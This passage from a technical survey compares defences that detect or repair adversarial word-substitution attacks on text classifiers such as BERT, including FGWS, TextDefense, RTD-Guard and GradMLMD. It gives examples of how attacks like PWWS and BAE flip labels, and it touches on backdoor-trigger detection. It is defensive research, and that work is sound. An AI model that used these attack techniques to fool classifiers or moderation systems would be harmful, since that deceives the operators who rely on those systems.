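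In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the model labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet". The model's confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points, and it was again 99.9% confident that the review was positive. DISP changed the start of the attacked text to "the little odoriferous and playful", and the model labelled the result positive with 79.3% confidence.

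Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts, and tuned $\delta$ on texts altered by a simple synonym attack. With RoBERTa as the target model, FGWS had a higher F1 than DISP in six of eight tests, an equal F1 in one and a lower F1 in one. FGWS caught 76% of the long reviews altered by PWWS and DISP caught 66%. Both had a false positive rate of about 9%.

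FGWS can't do much about misspellings. It selects a misspelt word for replacement because the word's frequency is zero, but a word that doesn't exist has no synonyms. FGWS also has difficulty with fluent substitutes, and Zhu and colleagues note that it weakens when an attack doesn't use rare words. An attack can try to evade FGWS by using only substitutes as frequent as the originals. When Mozes and colleagues imposed this restriction, attacks had fewer candidates and were much less successful. They didn't settle whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

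### Two systems called TextShield

In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) set out to protect classifiers that detect abusive and pornographic posts on Chinese social media. People who write such posts disguise telltale words by hand. They insert a meaningless symbol, split a character into its parts, write a word in Latin letters, switch from simplified to traditional characters, or replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar.

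TextShield uses an LSTM translation network to turn a disguised sentence back into the plain one. For each of the two tasks, the network was trained on two million pairs of altered and original sentences, which a program made by imitating the six disguises. TextShield also gives the classifier a small image of each character and its pronunciation, so that lookalikes and sound-alikes resemble the originals. The translator works without retraining the classifier, but the network that reads the images is trained together with the classifier, so Li and colleagues' claim that TextShield needs no retraining is true only of the translator. The translator learns to reverse only the kinds of edit in its training pairs.

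The other system with this name is unrelated. It comes from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, whose first author, Lingfeng Shen, is not the Lujia Shen of TextDefense. This is the TextShield that Tuck and Verma rebuilt for their tests of GPS. It uses saliency, a measure of how strongly each word influences the predicted label $y$. The simplest version is the gradient of the confidence with respect to the word's vector $w_i$,

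$$r_i = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial w_i},$$

averaged over the vector's numbers. Three other versions keep only positive gradients, compare the input with a neutral one, or add up gradients along a path from a zero vector to the word's own vector. An LSTM reads each of the four lists of scores, and a final network combines their outputs into one decision.

The signals come from the target model, as they do in WDR and GPS, but the LSTMs need adversarial examples for training, 2,000 for each label. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues trained the detector on three attacks and tested it on a fourth, which is a fairer test of generalisation than Tuck and Verma's tests of GPS. In twelve combinations of dataset and attack, the detector's F1 was between 90% and 98%, compared with 86% to 96% for WDR and 69% to 91% for FGWS. The WDR and FGWS figures came from an earlier paper, so the test texts may differ.

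However, all four attacks replace words, and two are versions of the same genetic algorithm, so the unseen attack was always somewhat familiar. F1 fell to about 85% on text with visually altered characters and to 77–81% on sentence-level attacks. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues conclude that a defence seems to perform worse as it becomes more general.

### TextDefense against three rivals

The TextDefense paper compares its detector with FGWS, DISP and the translator from the 2020 TextShield. The other three repair the text and flag it if the repair changes the target model's confidence by more than a threshold. The target model was BERT, and the AUCs were as follows.

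| Texts | Attack | FGWS | DISP | Translator | TextDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | TextBugger | 0.703 | 0.889 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| Amazon reviews | TextFooler | 0.831 | 0.850 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| Amazon reviews | PWWS | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Yelp reviews | TextBugger | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 0.775 | 0.798 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Yelp reviews | PWWS | 0.889 | 0.802 | 0.898 | 0.954 |
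| Twitter messages | TextBugger | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.881 |
| Twitter messages | TextFooler | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.824 | 0.930 |
| Twitter messages | PWWS | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.723 | 0.835 |

TextDefense has the highest AUC in seven of the nine cases, and the translator has the highest in the other two, both on TextBugger. The translator also has the highest F1 on Amazon reviews altered by TextFooler, with 0.944 against 0.933.

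Shen and colleagues interpret these results as showing the weakness they expected in each rival. DISP's results fit their account well. On every dataset, it does better on TextBugger, which includes misspellings, than on the two synonym attacks. FGWS's results fit less well. On Amazon reviews it is weakest on TextBugger, as they expected, but on Yelp the gap between TextBugger and TextFooler is only 0.01, and on Twitter it does best on TextBugger. TextBugger also replaces whole words, so it isn't a clean test of misspellings. A test on DeepWordBug, which only introduces misspellings, would have been clearer.

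The translator was trained on TextBugger and TextFooler but not on PWWS. On Amazon reviews, its AUC was 0.12 lower on PWWS than its average on the other two attacks, while TextDefense's was only 0.013 lower. This is good evidence that the translator depends on its training data. On Twitter, the translator's AUC dropped by 0.11, but TextDefense's also dropped by 0.07, even though it was not trained on any attack. Much of the translator's drop on Twitter probably comes from PWWS itself, which often changes the meaning of abusive messages.

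Shen and colleagues then tested the translator and TextDefense on five attacks that neither had met before.

| Attack | Translator | TextDefense |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.641 | 0.848 |
| BAE | 0.652 | 0.927 |
| Improved Genetic Algorithm | 0.723 | 0.973 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 0.930 | 0.987 |

TextDefense's weakest result, 0.848 on BERT-ATTACK, is 0.21 above the translator's. The translator works on DeepWordBug, whose misspellings resemble the TextBugger misspellings it was trained on. It does worst on the two attacks that use BERT to choose words that fit the sentence. It was trained to reverse misspellings and awkward synonyms, so it is unlikely to change a fluent word.

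### How fair the comparison is

Shen and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and their translator differs greatly from the original. They replaced the LSTM with T5, a pretrained text-to-text language model from Google, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 adversarial Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues had trained the original on 200 times as many sentence pairs per task. Shen and colleagues also left out the images and pronunciations of characters. Their results are therefore evidence about translation as a way to repair English text, but very little evidence about the system that Li and colleagues built. More training data might well improve the results on familiar attacks, though it wouldn't obviously help with PWWS or BERT-ATTACK.

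Shen and colleagues probably helped DISP when they scored each text by the change in the target model's confidence after the repair. The more obvious score was the share of words that DISP's discriminator flags as suspicious, but they found that this share overlapped heavily between clean and adversarial texts. On reviews altered by PWWS, they report F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.79 for DISP, higher than the 0.75 and 0.70 in Mozes and colleagues' earlier tests on other datasets. FGWS scored 0.81 and 0.88 in the new tests and 0.82 and 0.74 in the earlier ones.

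Some of the F1 scores for Twitter can't be right as described. Shen and colleagues say they chose the best threshold for each detector, so no F1 should be below 0.667, the score for flagging every text. FGWS and DISP score between 0.59 and 0.66 in four cases, so the AUCs are a safer basis for comparison.

The choice of attacks favours TextDefense in one respect. All of them stop as soon as the label flips, so they tend to leave the model with low confidence in the wrong label, and TextDefense's word scores shrink as that confidence rises. A restorer's score grows with confidence in the wrong label. A repair that lowers this confidence from 0.56 to 0.05 gives a score of 0.51, while one that lowers it from 0.98 to 0.05 gives 0.93. Shen and colleagues tested only their own detector on high-confidence examples, where the translator might have outperformed it.

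The comparison also leaves out every detector that already worked without knowledge of the attack, including robust density estimation, the most natural one to compare with TextDefense. The results support the claim that TextDefense generalises better than defences designed around particular edits, but they can't show whether word deletion is the best way to achieve this.

### An answer instead of a rejection

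A detector alone flags a text but doesn't label it, so a moderation service must still block the post, publish it, or pay someone to read it. A restorer provides a label immediately by repairing the flagged text and classifying the result. TextShield (2023) does this by replacing high-saliency words with their most frequent synonyms. On long film reviews, with BERT as the target model and TextFooler as the attack, it raised accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%.

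Restoration also makes false alarms less harmful. FGWS flagged about 9% of clean long film reviews when RoBERTa was the target model. A service that rejects flagged texts would lose these reviews, but most clean reviews keep their label after a needless repair. When Mozes and colleagues applied the word replacements to clean reviews and used the new labels, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. On short reviews it fell by 1.8 points, because each word matters more.

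The disadvantage of repairing text is that a failed repair gives a wrong answer without warning. After FGWS repaired long reviews altered by PWWS, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%, so RoBERTa still misclassified about a quarter of them. Fluent attacks are hard to repair as well as to detect. TextShield (2023) raised BERT's accuracy under BERT-ATTACK from 6–11% to only 63–65%, even though its training data for this test included examples of that attack.

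Tests count the original label as correct even when an attack has changed what the text means, so a repair can also be scored as correct when it mislabels the altered text. For example, a restorer gets credit for returning "positive" on an originally positive film review that the attack has made negative. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues checked 200 altered sentences and found that 93 to 96% had kept their true label, depending on the attack. The relabelling experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that changed labels are far more common.

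Detection and restoration can work together. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* argues that a detector lets the operator leave normal texts alone and apply other defences only to suspicious ones. TextDefense could serve as the detector for any restoration method. Wang and colleagues' randomised substitution method already detects and restores adversarial texts without a second network.

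Newer restorers may depend less on examples of attacks. *MaskPure* (2024) builds on randomised repair methods that first succeeded on images. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) prompts a large language model to rewrite the altered text, and reports that this improves accuracy under attack by over 65% on average. Prompting avoids the need for millions of sentence pairs but requires a much larger model than the classifier it protects.

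### When the attack is known

If a defender knows what most attacks look like, a specialised defence can be the better choice. The strongest case for this is TextShield (2020). Li and colleagues examined real disguised posts and found that over 98% used one of their six kinds of edit. They then collected 2,000 disguised abusive posts and 2,000 disguised pornographic ones from social media. The table gives a convolutional network's accuracy on posts with at most one disguised word.

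| Defence | Abusive posts | Pornographic posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| Baidu's commercial text corrector | 49.8% | 56.8% |
| Translator | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Translator with images and pronunciations, best version | 92.3% | 94.4% |

People wrote the posts in this test, while the translator was trained on a program's imitations of their tricks, so the test is more realistic than most. Accuracy on ordinary posts hardly changed. Training on a trick doesn't guarantee that the translator can reverse it. It corrected more than 60% of inserted symbols but fewer than 30% of sound-alike characters. The classifier could often still classify the post correctly, because one or two corrected words may be enough.

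The Amazon results allow a rough estimate of how predictable attacks must be. The translator leads TextDefense by 0.017 on TextBugger and trails it by 0.110 on PWWS. If a share $q$ of the adversarial texts comes from PWWS and the rest from TextBugger, the two detectors have the same overall AUC when

$$0.017\,(1-q) = 0.110\,q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.13$. (This assumes that the same clean texts serve for both attacks.) The translator is the better detector only if fewer than about one attack in eight is of the unfamiliar kind. The disguised Chinese posts would meet that condition easily, since fewer than 2% fell outside the six known kinds, but nobody has tested TextDefense on them.

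A spelling corrector is the obvious specialised defence against misspellings in English, and it works best on short texts. Adding one to DISP raised accuracy on altered short reviews from 80.8% to 85.0%, but lowered accuracy on long reviews from 93.1% to 90.9%. The long reviews contain many names and unusual words, and when Zhou and colleagues inserted a letter into a word, only about 4% of the words the corrector changed were ones they had altered.

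## Detectors that borrow a general language model

A language model trained only on ordinary text can detect that a word doesn't fit its sentence without having seen an attack, whereas a restorer has to learn what an attacker's edits look like. Detectors built on such a language model can therefore do without adversarial training data, as can detectors that use the target model alone. Comparing the accuracy of these two kinds of detector shows how much accuracy a defender gives up by not using a second network.

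### RTD-Guard, step by step

Zhu and colleagues presented RTD-Guard in March 2026. Its second network is an existing one, ELECTRA. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together on ordinary English. They hid about 15% of the tokens in each passage, and a small network, the generator, filled the gaps with plausible tokens. The other network, the discriminator, then classified each token as original or replaced. If the generator produced the original token, it counted as original. After training, they discarded the generator.

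Engineers normally retrain the discriminator for some other task, such as classification. RTD-Guard uses it unchanged, for the job it first learned:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector puts the mask token in place of the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The target model classifies the original text and the masked one. The score $S$ is the squared change in its confidence in the label it predicted for the original.
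4. The detector flags the text if $S$ exceeds 0.09.

The score is the same as GradMask's, so the two detectors differ only in how they choose the words to mask. A threshold of 0.09 requires the confidence to change by more than 0.3. A clean text whose confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.90 scores only 0.005.

In one of the paper's examples, the target model classified a news item about an email scam as science and technology with 97% confidence. After an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", the model classified the item as world news with 54% confidence. The discriminator flagged "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier on. With these masked, the model was 96% confident in science and technology, which leaves at most 4% for world news. The shift is therefore at least 0.50 and the score at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

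The discriminator doesn't have to find every altered word. An attack changed eleven words in an article about an Olympic cyclist, and masking five of them restored the model's confidence in "sport" to 98%. It also doesn't matter much if some of the discriminator's choices are wrong. In a third article, two of the five masks covered punctuation from a badly converted apostrophe that was there before the attack.

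ELECTRA's training resembles some attacks more than others. BAE fills gaps with BERT, which is almost exactly what ELECTRA's generator does. This probably explains why RTD-Guard is good at detecting BAE's fluent substitutes, which defeat detectors based on word rarity.

Zhu and colleagues say they are the first to use this training task for adversarial detection. A very similar procedure already existed for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger word later forces a chosen label. *BFClass* (2021) used an unmodified ELECTRA discriminator to find likely trigger words, removed them, and compared the model's predictions before and after. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) added ELECTRA to a detector that uses the attacked model's word attributions. This reduced false alarms but made the detector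 miss some poisoned texts.

### Results on the shared benchmark

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on part of the benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released, with BERT as the target model. The AUCs were as follows.

| Texts | Attack | RTD-Guard | WDR | GradMask | RDE | Gaussian density | FGWS | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | TextFooler | 0.984 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.935 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
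| News articles | PWWS | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.869 |
| News articles | BAE | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.716 | 0.663 |
| News articles | Stricter TextFooler | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.954 | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.659 |
| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.751 |
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.695 |
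| Long film reviews | BAE | 0.981 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.936 | 0.709 | 0.650 |
| Long film reviews | Stricter TextFooler | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.784 | 0.685 |
| Restaurant reviews | TextFooler | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.651 | 0.876 | 0.768 |
| Restaurant reviews | PWWS | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.944 | 0.663 | 0.910 | 0.748 |
| Restaurant reviews | BAE | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.953 | 0.663 | 0.703 | 0.665 |
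| Restaurant reviews | Stricter TextFooler | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.660 | 0.823 | 0.627 |

RTD-Guard comes first in 11 of the 12 combinations, but both RDE and WDR do better on long film reviews altered by the stricter TextFooler. Zhu and colleagues' figures for RDE are up to two points below those that Yoo and colleagues published, but this hardly affects the ranking. Against the published figures, RTD-Guard would still beat RDE in ten combinations and tie with it in one.

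GradMask is the most useful comparison because it uses only the target model. Averaged over the table, RTD-Guard's AUC is 0.981 and GradMask's is 0.961. At a false positive rate of 10%, RTD-Guard misses 1.7% of altered texts and GradMask misses 4.9%, so a service under constant attack would let through about a third as many altered texts with RTD-Guard as with GradMask. RTD-Guard also needs only the model's confidences, while GradMask needs its gradients. WDR, which also needs only the model's outputs, misses 4.2%, but it queries the model once per word and is trained on adversarial examples.

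The comparison does not include TextDefense. The most similar method it includes is WDR, which also removes each word in turn, but TextDefense could do better or worse than WDR on these texts. TextDefense's published AUCs on restaurant reviews are two to three points below RTD-Guard's, but the two methods were tested on different texts, with clean examples chosen differently.

### Why masking more words hurts GradMask

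Attacks often alter more than one or two words, so masking several should help a detector. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GradMask and RTD-Guard. As the number of masked words rose, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed level or improved.

The gradient ranks words by their influence on the current prediction. Many of the top-ranked words in an altered text are the attacker's substitutes, whereas in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning. If the detector masks only "moving" in the invented review "Leontien's film is moving, funny and superbly acted", two other words of praise still support a "positive" prediction. If it masks "moving", "funny" and "superbly", no praise remains, so the model's confidence drops and the detector raises a false alarm.

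ELECTRA ranks words by how badly they fit their context. In the same review, it would probably rank the unusual name first, which hardly affects the sentiment. According to Zhu and colleagues, the least natural words in clean text are typically names, rare terms and connecting words. The detector can therefore mask five tokens and leave most of a clean text's meaning intact.

F1 depends on the threshold, though, and masking more words generally raises the scores of clean texts. If GradMask kept the same threshold, a higher one might have recovered some of the lost F1. In Moon and colleagues' tests, its AUC hardly changed between one and three masked words, so the harm probably begins beyond three words or comes partly from the threshold.

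The explanation also suggests that RTD-Guard could fail when the oddest word in a clean text determines its classification, as a slang insult might in an abusive comment. Short texts have few other words to support the same classification. Zhu and colleagues left out the benchmark's short film reviews, where earlier detectors had done poorly. Masking five tokens would remove about a third of a typical review, which has 16 words.

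### How large the discriminator has to be

The main results use the largest ELECTRA discriminator to protect the standard version of BERT. The discriminator has 335 million parameters, about three times BERT's 110 million. A much smaller network provides most of the same benefit.

| Discriminator | Parameters | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 million | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Base | 110 million | 0.979 | 0.957 |
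| Large | 335 million | 0.981 | 0.965 |

The small discriminator, an eighth of BERT's size, still has a higher average AUC than WDR (0.965) or GradMask. It trails the large one most, by about 2.5 points, on news articles altered by BAE and the stricter TextFooler. These attacks make the subtlest edits, so a better knowledge of English plausibly matters most there. A smaller discriminator beats the large one in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, although Zhu and colleagues write that larger discriminators do progressively better across all of them.

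### Filling in the blanks

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents MLMD, a detector that masks each word of a text in turn and uses RoBERTa to propose three words for each gap. The target model classifies all the resulting versions, and MLMD flags the text if too many of them change its label. The idea is that ordinary texts occupy a limited region, which RoBERTa has learned. Refilling a gap in an ordinary text keeps it in that region, while refilling one in an adversarial text moves it back towards normal language, so the label often reverts.

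This takes three queries per word. The April 2025 version, from *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. If $u_i^j$ is the version with the $j$-th proposal for word $i$, and the text has $n$ words, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i \in \text{top } 30\%}\;\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(u_i^j) \neq \hat{y}(x)\right],$$

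where the bracket counts 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For an article of 40 words, the detector masks 12 words and checks 36 versions instead of 120. If 18 of them change the label, $S$ is 18/120, or 0.15. Clean texts mostly score close to 0.

In most of the 48 tests, the F1 of the shortcut, called GradMLMD, was no more than half a point below that of full masking. The paper supports the choice of gradients by noting that 86% of the words they skip don't matter for detection. But by the paper's own definition, at least 70% of all words don't matter, so skipping words at random would be expected to give a figure of at least 70%.

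To test whether the second network is worth adding, the same paper runs GradMLMD with and without the refilling step and adds refilling to GradMask. The table gives F1 averaged over four attacks (PWWS, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug).

| Texts | Target model | GradMLMD | GradMLMD without refilling | GradMask with refilling | GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | BERT | 95.7% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
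| News articles | Convolutional network | 96.0% | 92.7% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Long film reviews | BERT | 94.7% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| Long film reviews | Convolutional network | 91.3% | 86.9% | 81.0% | 76.1% |

Refilling helps in every row of the table, by one to five points. With BERT, the table's best detector without a language model is about two points behind the best with one, similar to the AUC gap between GradMask and RTD-Guard. With the older convolutional network, the gap is three to four points, and GradMask does poorly. The paper suggests that such networks are only moderately confident even about clean texts, so masking produces less distinct changes.

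The length of the text matters more. On short film reviews with BERT as the target, full masking with RoBERTa had an average F1 of 85.5%, compared with 79.7% for GradMask and 78.8% for WDR. On long reviews it had 94.6%, compared with 91.4% for GradMask and 93.9% for WDR. A second network therefore helps most on short reviews, where the target model's reactions are least reliable.

Some of the gain depends on borrowing a better language model than the one the classifier was built from. When Zhang and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps for a BERT classifier, F1 on news articles altered by TextFooler was 96.1%, lower than the 97.1% of WDR, which uses no second network. Using RoBERTa instead raised F1 to 98.5%. On short reviews, BERT was enough to beat WDR, 84.6% to 80.7%.

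When Zhu and colleagues filled RTD-Guard's five gaps with plausible words, its AUC on news articles was 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than with the gaps left blank. This seems to contradict the case for refilling, but RTD-Guard and GradMLMD measure different things. RTD-Guard removes several suspicious words together and records any change in confidence, so a blank is enough. GradMLMD removes one word at a time and counts only changed labels, and a plausible word can add enough evidence for the true label to change the prediction where a blank would not.

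Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the five tokens instead of masking them. This matters for customers of a commercial service, who may be unable to send it a mask token. Deletion lowered the AUC on news by about one point, but RTD-Guard still scored slightly higher than WDR on all four attacks.

### Perplexity

The simplest way to borrow a language model ignores the target model altogether. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model such as GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) defines its logarithm as the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens:

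$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A filter flags texts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so a few unlikely substitutes may raise it only slightly. Suppose an attacker changes 6 words in a 100-word review, about the rate at which TextFooler alters long film reviews, and each substitute is 1,000 times less likely than the original. If the probabilities of the other words stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of $1000^{0.06}$, or about 1.5. Ordinary reviews can easily differ from one another by more than that. Computing perplexity in short windows and taking the highest value reduces the problem, since one such substitute doubles the perplexity of a ten-word window.

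In the benchmark, perplexity reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 on news articles altered by TextFooler and PWWS, but only 0.65 to 0.67 on texts altered by BAE, whose substitutes are more fluent. Yoo and colleagues had already concluded that perplexity does better than chance but not well enough to serve as a detector. Unlike RDE, perplexity did better on the benchmark's far-boundary examples, where its AUC rose by two to six points. Yin and colleagues also found that it did better on such examples.

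*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with attacks on a chatbot, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can cause many false alarms. RTD-Guard masks odd words and checks whether they affect the classifier, which a perplexity filter doesn't do. ONION, a defence against backdoors that *WeDef* (2022) describes, also acts on individual words but selects them by perplexity. It measures how much GPT-2's perplexity drops when each word is removed, then deletes the words with the largest drops.

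### Attack-agnostic without being target-model-only

None of these detectors trains on adversarial examples, unlike the general anomaly detector in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which learns from the output of many attacks at once. But these detectors all depend on a network other than the target model.

| Detector | Borrowed network | What it needs from the target model | Role of adversarial examples |
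|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | ELECTRA | Confidences for two texts | None in training |
| GradMLMD | RoBERTa | Gradients, and labels for about 0.9 texts per word | To set the threshold |
| Perplexity filter | GPT-2 | Nothing | None in training |

GradMLMD sets its threshold to maximize F1 on labelled clean and adversarial texts, so it requires some attack data. A defender could instead set the threshold using only clean texts, whose scores cluster near 0.

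RTD-Guard's claim to be attack-agnostic rests on tests against four word-level attacks, three of which use some form of synonym. Zhu and colleagues left out misspellings, arguing that a spelling checker can often catch them. Misspellings might be harder for the method to handle, because ELECTRA splits unfamiliar words into pieces and each piece uses up one of the five masks. In one of the paper's examples, the substitute "Clockwork" took two. There is better evidence that GradMLMD can detect misspellings. It reached an F1 of about 94% on news articles that DeepWordBug had misspelt to fool BERT.

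Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on BERT, although the benchmark includes three other target models, and didn't compare it with MLMD or GradMLMD. They acknowledge that it needs a discriminator trained in the language of the texts. Where no discriminator covers a language or specialised jargon, detection would have to rely on the classifier alone. In separate tests on news articles altered by TextFooler, RTD-Guard and GradMLMD each beat WDR by about one point of F1, so their accuracy is similar. RTD-Guard is easier to deploy because it needs only two queries and no gradients.

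## Cost, thresholds and false alarms in use

RTD-Guard adds a second network and needs fewer queries than TextDefense, which has no second network. Shen and colleagues present doing without an auxiliary model as an advantage, because some defences need more resources to run than the classifier they protect. How much an operator benefits depends on whether memory, computing time, access to the model or examples of attacks are scarce.

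### What each detector requires

The table lists what each detector needs for a text of $n$ words.

| Detector | Runs of the target model per text | Access | Data for fitting or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDefense | $n+1$, or 11 with ten sampled words | Confidences | A few adversarial texts, for the threshold |
| WDR | $n+1$ | Raw scores | 2,400 to 3,000 texts, half of them adversarial |
| VoteTRANS | One for each substitute of each word | Labels | None, but it needs an attack program |
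| RDE | 1 | Hidden states | 8,000 clean training texts |
| GradMask | 2, and a gradient | Gradients | A threshold and the number of words to mask |
| UAPAD | 2 | Input vectors and gradients | Unrelated texts, and a strength for the push |
| GPS | 21 with 20 masked words, and a gradient | Gradients and hidden states | 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial |
| ADDMU | About 110 | Confidences, with dropout switched on | Clean texts, and 100 attacked ones for tuning |
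| RTD-Guard | 2, and one run of ELECTRA | Confidences | A threshold |

Because none of these detectors changes the target model, an operator can add one to a classifier already in use and remove it later.

Retraining the classifier can still require work on the detector. RDE's statistics describe the old model's hidden states, so the operator has to fit them again. The operator may also need to reset a detector's threshold, as the sharpness detector's losses between RoBERTa and DeBERTa suggest. WDR's small classifier transfers better to other models. Mosca and Rando-Ramirez trained it on DistilBERT's reactions and used it unchanged on other models, where its F1 on film reviews was 92% for BERT and 84% for both an LSTM and a convolutional network.

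Clean training data can also be hard to get. Gao and colleagues point out that some companies release a trained model but keep the customer data private, and that some datasets are too large to copy between platforms. TextDefense and UAPAD can work without such data, but RDE and FGWS need it.

### Timings and storage

Shen and colleagues measured the average time per text and the extra storage for TextDefense and the three rivals they had compared it with.

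| Detector | Seconds per text | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| TextDefense, two words | 0.007 | None |
| TextDefense, ten words | 0.027 | None |
| DISP | 0.032 | 876 MB |
| TextDefense, all words | 0.223 | None |
| Translator based on TextShield (2020) | 1.888 | 242 MB |
| FGWS | 3.906 | 78 GB |

TextDefense takes seven times as long as DISP, which runs two BERT networks, when it checks every word. It becomes faster than DISP only when the sample is cut to about ten words, which lowers its AUC on Amazon reviews by 0.01. The time grows in proportion to the number of queries, at about 2.5 milliseconds each, so the program probably ran the shortened copies of the text one after another. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. A service already running at capacity would need roughly 11 times the hardware to check ten words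 in every text, which is more than it would need to run one more network the size of BERT.

Longer texts take more time to check unless the detector checks only a sample of the words. Checking every word took 0.349 seconds for Yelp reviews, which average 149 words, but checking a sample of ten words took 0.027 seconds on both datasets.

The figures for FGWS probably reflect one wasteful implementation more than the method. Shen and colleagues' version stores a matrix of similarities between words, which would take up 78 GB if it covered every pair of about 140,000 words at four bytes per entry. FGWS needs only the nearest few neighbours of each word. Gao and colleagues found FGWS more than four times as fast as DISP, with 1,500 short film reviews taking 4.2 seconds rather than 19.2. Classifying the reviews with no detector took 3.4 seconds.

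Zhu and colleagues timed a different group of detectors on 2,444 news articles, using one workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. Their times aren't comparable with Shen and colleagues' because the texts and programs differ.

| Method | Total seconds | Multiple of plain classification |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with no detector | 8.9 | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 | 4.0 |
| Gaussian density | 40.6 | 4.6 |
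| RDE | 63.9 | 7.2 |
| FGWS | 78.3 | 8.8 |
| Perplexity | 123.1 | 13.8 |
| GradMask | 168.3 | 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 | 43.2 |

RTD-Guard takes four times as long as plain classification, although Zhu and colleagues describe the increase as only marginal. Two runs of the target model took 17.8 seconds and ELECTRA took the other 17.5. The smallest ELECTRA discriminator has one twenty-fourth of the parameters but still took 11.0 seconds, so much of the time must be spent on something other than the network's own arithmetic.

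WDR's multiple of 43 is expected, because it queries the model once per word and the median article has 44 words. RDE runs the target model only once per text, so its extra 55 seconds may be mostly one-off setup time. Classifying 8,000 training texts at the measured speed would take 29 seconds, and Yoo and colleagues reported about 25 seconds for fitting. If the measurement includes both, RDE would take little longer than plain classification once it is set up. GradMask needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about as long as two forward passes, so its multiple should be about 4. The measured multiple of 19 suggests an inefficient program.

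TextDefense isn't in this comparison. Going by its query count, it would need about 98 seconds with ten sampled words and 27 seconds with two. On this hardware, detection with the target model alone would be faster than RTD-Guard only if it sampled very few words.

GPS runs faster when it masks fewer words, so the operator can choose how long it takes. Tuck and Verma report that it took 28 to 249 seconds across the settings they tried, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for the sharpness detector and 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield (2023). Masking five words kept over 98% of GPS's performance, so the faster settings are the sensible choice.

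Timings on test sets that are half adversarial can also mislead. VoteTRANS stops as soon as checking one word leads it to flag the text as adversarial, so it finishes quickly on adversarial texts but checks every word of most clean ones. In tests by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, a clean long film review took five times as long as an adversarial one, and 47 times as long when RoBERTa's predictions were included in the vote. If only one text in a hundred were adversarial, the average time with RoBERTa would be nearly twice the published figure.

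### Thresholds when attacks are rare

In Shen and colleagues' balanced test on Amazon reviews, a threshold of 0.06 gave TextDefense a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 12%.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are adversarial. The detector flags 96 of the 100. It also flags 12% of the 9,900 clean texts, which is 1,188. Of its 1,284 alarms, 96 are right, or 7.5%. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts are adversarial, the detector raises about 10 true alarms and 1,199 false ones, so 0.8% of its alarms are right.

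In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is adversarial, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

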